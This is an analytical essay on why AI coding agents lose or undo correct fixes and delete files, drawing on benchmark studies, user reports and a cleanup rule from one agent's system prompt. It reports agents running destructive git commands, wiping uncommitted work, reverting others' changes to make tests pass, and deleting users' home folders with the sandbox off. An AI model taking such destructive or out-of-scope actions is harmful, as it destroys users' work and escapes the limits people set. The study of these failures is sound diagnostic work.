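At step 34 the agent made exactly this change, and the code at that point passes all the tests. Fourteen steps later it attempted the same fix again. SWE-Agent's `str_replace` command edits a file by finding a given stretch of text and putting new text in its place, so anything in the old text that the new text omits will disappear. This time the agent selected a longer stretch, which also contained the line that stores the field's `db_collation` setting (the rules for sorting and comparing its text). In outline, the edit had this effect:

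```
Text to replace:   the line that stores db_collation
                   the lines for the length check
Replacement:       the lines for the length check
```

The line for `db_collation` was gone, and `CharField` no longer worked. Kim and colleagues blame the failure entirely on this unnecessary edit, which they call a destructive overwrite.

The end of the run is less clear. The final patch contains no change to Django itself. It contains only `reproduce_error.py`, a scratch script for reproducing the bug, which cleanup should have removed. The overwrite alone does not explain the lack of Django changes, because a patch would normally show a deleted line. The suggested diagnosis is that the edits "cancelled out or broke the build", which does not establish whether the agent later restored the old file.

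### Reverts, overwrites and cleanup

Kim and colleagues distinguish overwriting a correct fix from additive corruption, in which the fix stays but a later addition breaks it. They give one example of each but do not count how many of the 97 lost fixes were of each kind. They have no category for deliberate reverts or for losses during cleanup.

Their additive example is also open to doubt. GPT-5 was working on the plotting library Matplotlib. The developers' fix replaced an imported class with a more general one and changed a type check to use it. The agent made the import change at step 48, and at step 70 it edited the type check but added an extra reference that made the tests fail. According to the diagnosis, the import change alone would have been enough. But if the agent replaced the import as the developers did, the unedited check would have referred to a class that the file no longer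 imported. The agent may have got the second half of the fix wrong, in which case it never had a complete fix to corrupt.

SWE-Agent has an `undo_edit` command that lets an agent deliberately revert the latest edit to a file. The study's tool-use tables show that, across six of the models on SWE-bench, agents called it 131 times, compared with 20,759 calls to `str_replace`. GPT-5 made 67 of the `undo_edit` calls and Qwen3-32B made 46. Since the total includes sensible reverts, agents seldom undid good work with this command. They may have done so in other ways, since the tables do not separate `git checkout` or `rm` from the tens of thousands of other shell commands.

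### Do longer runs lose more fixes?

Coding agents may lose fixes because a language model copes less well as its record of the conversation grows. Kim and colleagues checked for this by comparing run length with the type of failure, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 if two quantities are unrelated and 1 if they always rise together.

| | Correlation with length | Shortest quarter of runs | Longest quarter of runs |
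|---|---|---|---|
| Confused thrashing | 0.34 | 10.5% | 52.9% |
| Near-correct, then corrupted | 0.001 | about 10–11% | about 10–11% |

The rise in thrashing doesn't show that longer runs cause it. An agent that keeps trying different edits will have a longer run as a result, and a run must contain at least three edits to count as thrashing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot show which causes the other. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line agents, makes it plausible that thrashing lengthens runs. After a failed attempt to recover from an error, 18% of the agents stopped at once, and the other 82% continued without making real progress.

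The result for near-correct edits is more informative. Corruption of these edits made up a constant share of failures as runs grew longer, but that share should have grown if long conversations were the main reason agents damage good edits. The median gap between the near-correct edit and the one that spoiled it was six steps, and in the 64 cases used to analyze delay, the gap was strongly correlated with the length of the run (0.77). Kim and colleagues conclude that longer runs do not make corruption more probable, but a constant share of failures is not enough to show this. Measuring the probability would also require data on the runs, short and long, in which the agent kept its fix.

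### Testing the code after every step

Cim and colleagues avoid the problem of token overlap by running tests. After each of the agent's steps, their software saved the difference between the current files and the starting commit. After the run, they ran the benchmark's hidden tests on every distinct version. The agent saw none of the results, so the measurement could not affect its behaviour. A fix counts as correct if it passes, whether or not it resembles the developers' patch.

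The table covers the runs in which the agent had a correct fix at some point, all of which used OpenHands. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks that take longer.

| Model | Benchmark | Fix stays correct | Breaks, then correct again | Ends broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Verified | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Multilingual | 82% | 10% | 8% |
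| Laguna-XS.2 | Verified | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Multilingual | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Verified | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |

In every row, agents that broke a correct fix repaired it more than half the time. Some of these temporary breaks may be deliberate and harmless, as when an agent stashes its fix to test the old code and then restores it.

The solve rates imply only about 35 permanently lost fixes across the four rows for Qwen3-Coder and Laguna, and the 1% for Qwen3-Coder on Verified is about two runs. Each agent attempted each task once, so the difference between 4% and 5% is not meaningful, though both models' higher rates on Multilingual suggest that agents lose more fixes on tasks they find harder.

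The agents had many chances to break a correct fix because they kept working after making it. In successful runs, Qwen3-Coder and Laguna took a median of 35–60% of their steps after the code was correct. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 the figure was 54%, although the study doesn't report how often that model broke a correct fix. Agents spent about half to two thirds of these later steps on checking, such as running tests, and another 15–29% on reading files. Wrapping up, which includes deleting temporary files, took 6–12%. Further edits to the source code took 2–6%, except with Seed-OSS, where they took 19%.

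This breakdown covers only successful runs. It shows that agents routinely delete files after solving the task, but not what agents were doing when they lost their fix. Cim and colleagues attribute the losses to later edits in general and, like Kim and colleagues, do not separate reverts, overwrites and cleanup.

### Does the extra work do more harm than good?

An agent that stopped at its first correct fix would never lose one, but it cannot see the hidden tests and has to judge by its own, which are less reliable. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) examined what happens after the agent's own tests pass, using about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified. The hidden tests still failed in about 30% of runs after the agent's own tests had passed. Some of the extra work is therefore needed, so it is useful to compare how many correct fixes it breaks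 with how many faulty ones it repairs.

To make that comparison, Yang and colleagues asked what would have happened if each run had ended once the same code had passed the agent's own tests twice. The effect on the success rate is a product of three numbers:

```
change in success rate = − (share of runs that the rule stops)
                         × (share of those in which the code later changed)
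                         × (net repairs per change)
```

Net repairs are the faulty versions that later work fixed, minus the correct ones it broke. For every 100 runs in which the code changed after the second pass, Qwen3.6-27B made about eight net repairs with SWE-agent and seven with mini-SWE-agent, a simpler harness. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later work broke 18 more versions than it fixed. Stopping early would have raised that model's success rate by 0.9 percentage points.

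How often the agent changed its code depended heavily on the harness. After the rule would have stopped the run, the agent changed its code in 40% of cases with SWE-agent and 10% with mini-SWE-agent, using the same model. The taxonomy of the 914 failures covers only SWE-agent runs. More editing gives an agent more chances to spoil a correct fix, so the share of corrupted fixes could well be lower with other harnesses.

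Yang and colleagues also tried restoring the last version that had passed the agent's own tests, whenever the agent had changed it and never seen the tests pass again. This raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate by at most 0.4 points. They had first measured a gain of 1.3 points, but most of it came from a scoring error. Their original scoring left out staged changes, so when an agent had run `git add` on its fix, the final patch could look empty, as if the agent had discarded its work. Any study that counts lost fixes from `git diff` alone risks the same mistake. Cim and colleagues avoid it by comparing against the starting commit.

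The models were poor judges of when they had finished. When Yang and colleagues asked the agent at its first passing test whether it wanted to submit, it agreed in only 6–7% of 439 cases. In 61–72% of the cases where it carried on, the code already passed the hidden tests. Agents outside programming can also fail to notice that they have finished. *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025) describes a phone agent that, when asked to turn on Bluetooth, may keep pressing the switch and turn it on and off again. Each press reverses the last, so an agent that doesn't notice it has succeeded undoes its work by pressing again. The paper presents this as a typical error but gives no rate for it.

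### Evidence from stronger models

Most of these measurements come from open models or from the GPT-5 generation of 2025. GPT-6 Luna is the only recent commercial model with a measured rate of broken fixes in repository code. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested the strongest models in a different setting, where agents repaired faults in running business applications. Its ten configurations include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. To pass, an agent had to restore the service and satisfy a safety check that the repair survived a restart and that the agent had changed nothing outside its permitted scope.

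In 1,638 runs, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but 672 of these runs still failed. In about half of the failures, the service had not recovered, often because of damage left by the original fault. Another 329 failed the safety check, and Fu and colleagues describe these as agents "undoing their own success".

That label is too broad for many of the 329. In 145 of them, the agent had moved a maintenance window to a time that was still unsafe, which seems more like a wrong choice than a reversal. The reversal is clearer in 38 runs, where the agent corrected the size of a connection pool (the set of database connections that a program keeps open) and later raised it past its allowed maximum. Those 38 are 2.3% of the runs with a full fix, which is within the range that Cim and colleagues found for code.

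Agents that changed nothing more after the full fix passed in 70% of runs, and those that made further changes passed in 53%. Some of that gap must exist because an agent that sees its repair failing has good reason to try something else. Fu and colleagues did compare runs within the same task on a related measure, the time between the agent's last correct action and its declaration that it was done. On 11 of 12 tasks, agents that finished within two minutes passed more often than those that took five minutes or more, by 20 points on average. Differences in task difficulty cannot explain that result, but some agents may have taken longer because their repairs had gone badly.

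## Why do coding agents revert their work when no one penalises impact?

No developer has reported training a coding agent with an impact penalty. "Offsetting" still accurately describes an agent cancelling its own fix, but it does not explain why the agent did so. The simulated agent earned more reward by putting the vase back on the belt, but a coding agent that restores an old file must have some other reason.

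User reports leave little doubt that agents run destructive git commands. After one user complained in *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, Cursor's staff replied that they knew the agent sometimes did this. The blogger yurukusa, in *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, cites three independent reports of lost uncommitted work between 25 April and 8 May 2026. At least five causes are plausible, and they would leave different traces in a trajectory.

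### An instruction to leave a clean tree

A user's standing instructions may tell an agent to leave the working tree clean at the end of each task. The agent in the invoice task would then see three entries in `git status` and try to clear them by committing, discarding or stashing the changes. If another instruction forbids commits without permission, an agent that follows both rules exactly has to discard or stash its own fix.

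The same pressure arises without a written rule when a git operation needs a clean tree. *Cursor deleting critical files on remote pi by git commands* describes a user asking the agent to synchronise a project between a PC and a small remote computer. The agent logs in to the remote machine and runs `git stash push -u` to clear the tree so that the next push succeeds. The command also removes untracked files from the disk, including files that the machine needs. The user presents this as a typical sequence rather than a log of one session, and the lost files were the user's own.

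*Composer 2 deleted pending changes* describes a case that comes closer to an agent undoing its own result. After a long conversation with Cursor's Composer 2 model, a user asked for a pull request (a set of commits for others to review) with only the interface and style changes. While preparing it, the agent lost the rest of the uncommitted work, about three quarters of what the conversation had produced. Cursor's staff replied that the model should have stashed the other changes or made a backup branch first. They did not identify the command that caused the loss, and their recovery advice covers both a reset and a stash.

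In both cases the pressure came from a git operation the user had asked for, so neither tests the effect of a standing instruction. If such instructions do cause agents to discard their results, the losses should occur mostly at the end of a run, after the tests have passed, and less often when agents are allowed to commit.

### A failing test that the agent blames on its fix

After fixing a bug, an agent usually runs more tests, and one of them may fail. The fix may be wrong, but it's also possible that the test expects the old behaviour, the failure was there before the fix, or the output came from an earlier version of the code. An agent that always blames its latest change will sometimes revert a correct fix.

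Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, tested what happens when test output is out of date. They took 27 short Python tasks and prepared a correct and a faulty version of the function for each. They gave Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, the correct version and a report of test results, and asked for a revision. The model could return the code unchanged. Five attempts per task gave 135 starts from correct code.

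- When the report described the code that the model had been given, the model broke it in 4 of 135 cases.
- When the report came from the faulty version, and so listed failures that no longer existed, the model broke the code in 34 of 135 cases.

The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 37. Gao and colleagues give the example of a function that encrypts text by moving each letter along the alphabet. The faulty version moved letters by 12 places and the repaired one by 4. When the model was given the old failure report again, it changed the 4 back to 12.

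This is the best evidence for any of the five causes, because the starting code was identical and only the report differed. But the model was small and several generations old, the tasks were single functions, and the model could not rerun the tests. Even so, it left the code correct in three quarters of the cases where the report was false. A modern agent has better ways to check, though it can still see outdated results, such as those from a test run that started before its last edit.

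Agents also blame correct changes when the test output is up to date. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes an agent that repaired failing tests in a company's production code. Engineers frequently told the developers that the agent had reverted the change blamed for the failure, or otherwise edited the source code, when it should have updated the test. The developers then added a setting that let the agent change some test files. If the agent could not edit tests before, reverting the change was one of its few ways to make them pass. However, the change was somebody else's, and an agent may judge its own work differently.

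*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar decision. A coding agent had added a call to `consume()` in an XML library to mark each element as processed. The call also empties the element, and the agent had placed it before the code that reads the contents, so a test failed. A second agent, running on a Qwen model, had to fix this. In one attempt, it removed the call. The failing test passed, but three others broke because the library now reported processed elements as unexpected input. In another attempt, the agent also had a commit message explaining the call's purpose. It kept the call but moved it after the reading step, and every test passed.

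The two attempts show how an agent can remove a wanted change because one test fails, even though the change was only in the wrong place. Two attempts are too few to show that the message made the difference.

If misplaced blame is a common cause, reverts should cluster after failing tests and become rarer when each test result includes the version of the code it came from.

### A stash that the agent never restores

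To find out whether its fix caused a failure, an agent can test the old code while the fix is stashed:

```
git stash
pytest tests/test_invoice.py
git stash pop
```

The user receives the old code if the agent reaches its step limit before running the last command or gets distracted by the test results.

Agents often join commands on one line, which can leave their work stashed for a less obvious reason. In `git stash && pytest && git stash pop`, each `&&` runs the next command only if the one before it succeeded, and `pytest` counts as unsuccessful when any test fails. The agent wants to find out whether the test fails on the old code, but if it does, the shell never runs `git stash pop`. If the commands were joined with semicolons instead, the shell would run `git stash pop` even after a failed test.

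Restoring the work with `git stash pop` can also fail. If the agent had already committed the fix, `git stash` finds nothing to save, and the later `pop` applies whatever older stash is on top of the stack. If the same lines have changed since the stash was made, the `pop` ends in a conflict, and git writes both versions into the file. Git keeps the stash entry, so the work is still safe, but little will run until the conflict is resolved, and `git reset --hard` quickly clears it.

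In an online comment, a Claude Code user describes the agent stashing changes against instructions, running a bulk search and replace that altered far too many files, and then restoring the stash, which produced many conflicts. Unable to repair the result, the agent ran a hard reset. The user says this happened several times but gives no log. *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a report by James_Prejsnar, also describes damage followed by a destructive recovery. Several agents working in parallel had overwritten uncommitted files, and Cursor's staff gave advice on recovering files that `git clean` had removed.

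A conflict can undo a fix that someone has already committed and pushed. *When the Watchdog Fights Your Fix* (2026) traces one such case to a maintenance script that used no language model. The script stashed local changes, pulled the latest version of the project and popped the stash. Its folder still held old copies of two files that the author had fixed and pushed from another folder, and the stash had recorded those old copies as changes. When the `pop` hit a conflict, the script ran `git add -A`, which stages everything in the folder, including the old copies. An agent that resolved a conflict this way would reverse its own fix.

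These commands can produce such losses, but no known study counts how often agents forget a stash. The step-by-step records of Cim and colleagues may already show how many of the temporary breaks begin with `git stash` and how many of the lost fixes are still in a stash. A forgotten stash is recognisable because edits to tracked files vanish together, new files stay where they are, and the trajectory contains a stash with no `pop` after it.

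### Edits that the agent no longer recognises

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. If the summary leaves out an edit, the agent may later see a change in `git diff` that it can't explain, take it for a mistake and restore the old file.

An agent that has forgotten making an edit will revert it only if it also treats unexplained changes as disposable. A model that has learned to leave a user's edits alone, as OpenAI tried to teach GPT-5.3-Codex, should therefore also keep its own forgotten edits.

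*Claude Code Gotchas* (2025), from the database company DoltHub, recommends that users who clear the conversation also run `git reset --hard` on their branch, because otherwise Claude Code cannot tell new code from existing code. This avoids the confusion by discarding the agent's work. DoltHub does not measure how often the confusion leads to reverts.

A bug in Claude Code came close to testing what happens when Claude loses the reasoning it normally uses to see why it made earlier edits. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company changed the harness on 26 March 2026 to delete old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. Instead, the harness deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. Until the fix on 10 April, users complained that the model was forgetful and repetitive and chose odd tools.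 Anthropic attributes these complaints to the missing reasoning, but does not list reverted edits among the symptoms. For part of the same period, Claude Code also ran with a lower default reasoning effort, so it is hard to tell which change caused a given complaint.

The closest match in the complaints is *Composer 2 keeps reverting and reapplying code changes repeatedly*, in which a user watched the agent remove and restore the same edits in a loop. Cursor's staff confirmed the problem from the logs and said it was a known pattern, also seen with other models, in which the model does not detect that its edits are already in place and tries to make them again. They also suggested starting a new chat. The model was therefore probably working from an out-of-date version of the file rather than missing its history, because a new chat would correct the outdated version but has no history at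 all.

The software around the model can make it look as if an agent has undone its own work. In *Cursor editor keeps removing changes made by AI agent*, one user thought the edit tool was applying changes to a version of the document that lacked the agent's earlier edits. Another saw the agent say that the tool had reverted its code and that it would try a different method. In *Agent changes in non-opened file revert on file open*, Cursor's staff confirmed that a file open in both the review tab and the ordinary editor could lose changes without the model doing anything.

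Another report seems to link reverts directly to shortened histories, but the evidence is weak. *Edit tool changes to git-tracked files silently reverted during context compaction*, a page that summarises a report from Claude Code's issue tracker, states that edits to tracked files returned to their last committed version when the harness compressed the conversation, while newly created files survived. Forgetting by the model would not explain why only the new files survived. Commands such as `git stash` and `git checkout -- .` leave new files in place, so a git command run by the harness or the model fits the report better. In Razumovskiy's test of summarising in Cursor, no edits were lost this way.

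Kim and colleagues found a median gap of six steps between a nearly correct edit and the one that spoiled it. This also counts against forgetting as the main cause, because a harness seldom needs to summarise such a recent part of the conversation. Forgetting could still matter in sessions lasting several hours, which are unlike benchmark runs. If forgetting is the cause, reverts should follow soon after a summary and affect edits from before the summary much more than later ones.

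### Results that training never graded

Developers can train coding agents on runs that pass automatic tests. Jiang and colleagues name two pipelines, SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, that use test outcomes to select successful runs. Suppose a model were trained on the invoice task with tests that checked the rounding but not `report.csv`. A run that kept the report and a run that deleted it would receive the same grade, so the model would learn nothing about keeping it. If the training also slightly rewarded tidy folders or short patches, the run that deleted the report would score higher.

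This is an inference. No known experiment has trained two agents, one graded on such extra deliverables and one not, and compared how many each deletes.

Missing grades also explain only part of the problem. The tests do cover the fix to `invoice.py`, so this kind of training should make models better at keeping it. Almost all the losses researchers have measured are of tested fixes, so missing grades cannot directly account for them.

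Grading could also contribute, because a run in which the agent breaks its fix and repairs it in time counts as a success. A model trained to imitate successful runs may therefore learn to make the needless edit that broke the fix. This is also untested, but researchers could test it by removing such runs from the training data.

### Does "offsetting" explain anything here?

The best argument that coding agents do face an impact penalty is that an instruction to leave a clean tree contains the main parts of one. The baseline is the last commit, and the distance from it is the number of entries in `git status`. When the tests pass, the agent can count the bug as fixed, much as the simulated agent collected its one-time reward for lifting the vase. But `git status` still lists changes, and restoring `invoice.py` shortens the list. Nobody has to train this penalty into the model, because it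 comes from an instruction in the prompt.

The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the simulated agent kept its reward after the vase broke, whereas a coding agent graded on its final code loses credit if it loses the fix. An agent trained this way has a reason to preserve the fix, and it can often satisfy the instruction by committing. If it knows that the fix works, it would discard it only if it misunderstood the instruction, taking "clean" to mean that nothing may differ from the last commit, including what the user asked for. An agent that reverts by plain error understands the instruction but is wrong about the code or about what its command will do.

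More evidence supports plain error. Kim and colleagues attribute the loss of nearly correct fixes to "overconfident refinement", in which the agent keeps editing code that needs no improvement. They infer this from the edits and did not measure confidence, but their Django example supports them, because the agent repeated a fix it had already made. It also deleted a `db_collation` line that was in the original file, which moved the code further from the baseline, whereas offsetting would have moved it closer. The agent left its scratch script in the final patch, though it would have removed that first if it had been trying to leave a clean tree.

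Agents can lose fixes in this way simply by carrying on. Gao and colleagues write the effect of one more revision as

```
change in P(correct) = (1 − q) · α − q · β
```

where `q` is the probability that the code is correct now, `α` is the chance that a revision repairs faulty code, and `β` is the chance that it breaks correct code. Another revision does harm on average once `q` exceeds α / (α + β). Suppose, for illustration, that `α` is 0.3. With the 3% breakage rate that they measured for up-to-date reports, revising is worthwhile until the code is 91% likely to be correct. With the 25% rate for outdated reports, it stops being worthwhile at 54%.

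In another experiment, they made the smaller Qwen2.5-7B revise its code three times, even if the code was already correct. With accurate and current test reports, 82.0% of the programs were correct after one revision and 67.3% after two. Nobody had asked for a clean working tree, and no reward favoured the old version. These figures exaggerate the risk because a real agent can choose to stop, but they show that repeated revision alone can destroy correct work.

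But the evidence for error comes mostly from code edits and from benchmarks that grade a fix rather than a tidy folder containing extra deliverables. An agent could delete `report.csv` at the end of a task for a quite different reason from the one that spoiled the Django fix.

### Observations that would settle it

The most helpful observations would be what happened just before the revert and whether reverts become more common when the prompt asks for a clean working tree.

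| Cause | What should come just before the loss | Effect of asking for a clean tree |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-tree instruction | Passing tests, then `git status` | More losses, unless the agent may commit |
| Blaming the fix | A failing test | Little or none |
| Forgotten stash | `git stash`, then a test of the old code | Possibly more, since a stash already makes the tree look clean |
| Unrecognised edits | A summary of the conversation | Possibly more, since unexplained edits look like clutter |
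| Ungraded results | Passing tests | More losses of ungraded files, not of the fix |

Agents spend much of a run working on code that is already correct, so many reverts will follow a passing test by chance. To tell whether passing a test prompts reverts, researchers would have to compare how often agents revert in the few steps after a pass with how often they do so after a failure.

If agents discarded more finished work under a clean-tree prompt, that would not settle the question either, because three other causes could produce the same increase. A better experiment would independently vary whether agents are asked for a clean tree and whether they may commit. If agents discard finished work mainly when they must leave a clean tree and may not commit, the instruction is acting like an impact penalty. If they lose as much work in all four conditions, error is the better explanation.

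Researchers could also correct the agent's beliefs and see whether it still reverts. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) used this method on failed coding runs in general. The researchers found a false claim in the agent's reasoning, gave the agent evidence against it and let the run continue. One agent had added a check that the built-in rule chains of the Linux firewall tool iptables do not need. After seeing the manual and a test result, it dropped the check and solved the task. In 162 of 182 such replays, the agent repaired the defect linked to the false claim, usually with a small change to the patch. Most of the failed runs still failed after the researchers corrected all the key false claims in them, so wrong beliefs were only part of the problem.

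For reverts, the correction would be to tell the agent that its fix works and that the failure came from an old test run. An agent that had blamed its fix for the failure should then keep it, but an agent that was clearing the working tree because of an instruction would have no new reason to stop.

Some agents may state their reason outright. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) studies runs in which an agent acknowledges a problem in its reasoning and goes ahead anyway, using a judge built from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find such passages in full trajectories. An agent that writes that a restore will remove the fix, and then runs it to get a clean tree, has not misunderstood the code. The absence of such a passage would be much weaker evidence, because an agent does not write down every reason for what it does.

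## What goes wrong when an agent deletes files to tidy up?

An agent that tidies up at the end of a task has to decide which of the files it made are scratch files and which are deliverables. The file system gives it very little help. For a user with the account name `dana`, the command `ls -l` might print this at the end of the invoice task:

```
-rw-r--r--  1 dana  staff   1204  7 Oct 14:06  invoice.py
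-rw-r--r--  1 dana  staff   8312  7 Oct 14:09  report.csv
-rw-r--r--  1 dana  staff    412  7 Oct 14:02  repro.py
```

The listing shows each file's owner, size and time of last change. All three files belong to `dana` because the agent works under the user's account, so the listing doesn't show which files the agent made. Git doesn't show this either, because it marks both new files with `??`.

File names only hint at which file is the deliverable. A table of totals looks more like a result than a script called `repro.py`, but suppose the user had asked for a script that reproduces the rounding error, to attach to a bug report, and the agent had generated `report.csv` only to check the script. Then `repro.py` would be the deliverable and `report.csv` the scratch file, though the folder would look the same.

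An agent may also leave files that the user did not ask for but might want to keep, such as a log of a long run, notes on what it tried, or a new test for the bug it fixed.

A leftover script wastes a few seconds of the user's time, whereas deleting a report wastes at least the time it takes to make it again. If those times are ten seconds and twenty minutes, an agent should delete a file only when it is more than 99% sure that the user does not want it.

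### A cleanup rule in detail

KISS Sorcar is an open-source coding agent from the University of California, Berkeley. Its developer, Sen (2026), in *KISS Sorcar*, explains the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every task) rule by rule. The cleanup rule has four parts:

1. The agent must create all temporary, scratch and intermediate files in `./tmp/`, a folder inside the project, and never directly in the project's top folder. Research notes, downloads and build outputs all count as temporary.
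2. Before it finishes, the agent must delete every file it created in `./tmp/` during the session, naming each one in an `rm -f` command.
3. It must not delete files it did not create, or the folder itself if that existed before.
4. It must then run `ls ./tmp` to confirm that its files are gone, and it may not report success while any of them remains.

Without such a rule, Sen writes, the model left temporary files throughout the project, in the home folder, and in the system's temporary folder. Those in the project were hard to tell from legitimate files. The rule makes the agent decide what a file is for when it creates the file, which is when it is most likely to know. The file system doesn't otherwise mark scratch files, but the agent can tell from the path that `./tmp/repro.py` was one, even hours later and even if the harness has summarised the conversation.

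The other parts limit the damage from a careless command. Sen warns that `rm -rf tmp/*` would also destroy files from other sessions and the developer's own scratch work. The prompt includes a ready-made command because agents that had to write their own sometimes deleted too much. `rm -f` without `-r` cannot delete a folder, so a wrong path does less harm. It also prints no error if a file does not exist, so a mistyped name would look like a successful deletion, but the `ls` afterwards would reveal the mistake.

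In the invoice task, an agent following the rule would put `repro.py` in `./tmp/` and `report.csv` in the project folder. It would then clean up with `rm -f ./tmp/repro.py`, which affects neither the fix nor the report. `git clean -fd` would have deleted both `repro.py` and `report.csv`, because they are untracked.

The rule does not cover the debug print, which is a single line in a file the agent has to keep. Sen's prompt template for tasks that speed up existing code includes an instruction to remove diagnostic code at the end. Sen expects the final checklist in the system prompt to enforce this instruction. The checklist requires the agent to reread every file it modified but does not mention diagnostic code.

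### How the rule could delete a wanted report

Part 3 of the rule protects files according to who made them, which keeps the user's files safe. But the agent made both `report.csv` and `repro.py`, so only the report's location protects it.

An agent could easily put the report in the wrong place. The prompt counts "intermediate files" and build outputs as temporary, and a table that a program generates could pass for either. The agent might also write the totals to `./tmp/report.csv` while it was still checking them and then forget to move the file. The end of the task would go like this:

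1. The agent compares the user's requirements with what it has produced. The fix works and the report exists, so the check succeeds.
2. It deletes `./tmp/repro.py` and `./tmp/report.csv`, both of which it created during this session.
3. It runs `ls ./tmp`, sees that both files are gone and reports success.

The agent has followed the cleanup rule exactly, but the user has no report. Part of the problem is that the checklist has the agent verify the requirements before it deletes anything, and afterwards verify only that the files are gone. Nothing prompts it to check whether its `rm` command includes a deliverable.

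Two other instructions make this outcome less likely. When the agent works on KISS Sorcar's own code, it must put anything the user can use after the task in a directory and add it to git. Git would then have a copy of the report even if the agent later deleted the file from disk. Sen's templates for long research tasks tell the agent to write its final report to `./reports`, so it does not have to guess where the report belongs. But a user who types an ordinary request like the invoice task may not think to name a folder.

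KISS Sorcar's use of git could cause the same loss even if the agent deleted nothing. The agent normally works in a git worktree, a second copy of the project's files on a separate branch. When the user accepts the result, the harness commits the changes, merges the branch and removes the worktree. Many projects list `tmp/` in `.gitignore`. In those projects, the commit would leave out a report in `./tmp/`, and removing the worktree would delete the report.

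### Scratch files that something else still needs

Sen's prompt also contains instructions that conflict with the cleanup rule. For web research, the agent must keep notes on each site it visits in a file named `./tmp/information-{unique_id}.md`. Under the research instructions, this file is the agent's "proof of work", and its absence at the end of the task is a violation. But the final checklist lists `information-*.md` among the files the agent must delete before it finishes.

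The agent must also keep a log, `./tmp/PROGRESS.md`, when it works on KISS Sorcar's own code, so that later sessions can continue where earlier ones stopped. When a long task fills the model's context, the agent hands over to a new session by calling `finish`, which also ends tasks. The cleanup rule applies before any call to `finish`, so an agent that followed it literally would delete the log before the next session could read it. The handover includes a summary, which would limit the damage.

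The notes are evidence that the agent did the research, and the log is working material for the next session. Both look like scratch because users might never open them, but a file in `./tmp/` can still be useful.

The same is true of tests. The prompt tells the agent to begin a bug fix by writing a test that reproduces the problem, and Sen values such tests because they stay in the project and catch the bug if it returns. But the checklist tells the agent to delete scratch scripts. `repro.py` reproduces a bug, so whether the agent should keep it depends on whether the agent thinks of it as a test.

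KISS Sorcar may not always follow the cleanup rule. Sen's audit of 91 real tasks found that the agent skipped the required code checks in 7 of the 10 tasks that modified code. A second audit found that it had not created the mandatory notes file in any of 4 research tasks. Sen has since made both instructions more explicit, but the results suggest that agents would also sometimes ignore a cleanup rule, however it was worded.

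### Benchmarks that count leftovers

Researchers who measure untidy agents have to draw the same line between scratch files and deliverables. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, built a benchmark of about 7,400 tasks to find out how often coding agents change things they should leave alone. Two of its measures concern new and deleted files:

- *File Create* counts a fault if the agent leaves behind a file that nobody requested. Temporary files do not count if the agent removes them before the end.
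- *File Delete* counts a fault if a file from the original repository is missing at the end and nobody asked for its removal.

An agent would therefore get a fault for leaving `repro.py` in the folder, but not for deleting it. Deleting `report.csv` would not count under *File Delete* either, because the file was never in the original repository. A third measure, in which a language model reads the log of the run and judges whether the agent did what the task required, might catch the loss. The judge should notice a missing report if the task asked for one, but it has less reason to fault the agent for deleting a useful log or test.

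In the code-writing tasks, agents deleted original files in at most 0.5% of cases. Several agents left behind unrequested files more often than that. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, left them in 4.7% of cases, and the OpenHands harness with a Qwen model left them in 10.3%. Deletions were much more common in file-management tasks, where two harnesses, smolagents and OpenHands, removed files without being asked in 8–24% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these tasks tell the agent to delete a particular file, so the agent is already deleting things when it goes too far.

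None of these figures measures how often agents delete their own deliverables. Training a model on the two file measures alone would create the same incentive to delete `report.csv` as rewarding it for tidy folders.

### A stray `~/`

The best-known deletions by coding agents destroyed the user's own files rather than the agent's results. They matter here because they show how a cleanup command can target the wrong files.

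In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quotes the explanation that Claude gave after reading the user's log, which contained this command:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

`rm` deletes every path in its list, `-r` makes it delete folders and everything inside them, and `-f` stops it from asking for confirmation. The first three paths are folders in the project. The shell replaces `~` with the location of the user's home folder, so the last path covers the user's documents, settings and most other personal files.

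Claude called the extra path an accident. A model explaining a command afterward cannot be sure why an earlier session wrote it, but an accident is plausible because the other three paths are typical of a project cleanup.

Deleting those three paths could also have destroyed useful work. A folder called `tests` might hold throwaway scripts or the project's test suite, and `patches` might hold the changes that the user wanted. It isn't clear from Willison's quotation who made the folders or whether anyone needed them. Without the stray `~/`, the command would have looked like ordinary tidying, and few people outside the project would have heard of it.

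### A temporary folder named `$HOME`

In July 2026, several users complained that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's work on Codex, said that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions mostly happened when Codex had full access to the computer (quoted in Willison, 2026). In these cases the user had turned off the sandbox, which limits the files an agent's commands can reach, and was not using auto review, which rejects high-risk actions. The model tried to use the `HOME` variable to define a temporary folder and then deleted `$HOME` by mistake.

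`HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that the shell passes to the programs it starts. It normally holds the location of the user's home folder, where many programs keep their settings. A developer who wants to test a program without touching those settings can point `HOME` at an empty folder during the test. That folder is temporary, and someone has to delete it afterward.

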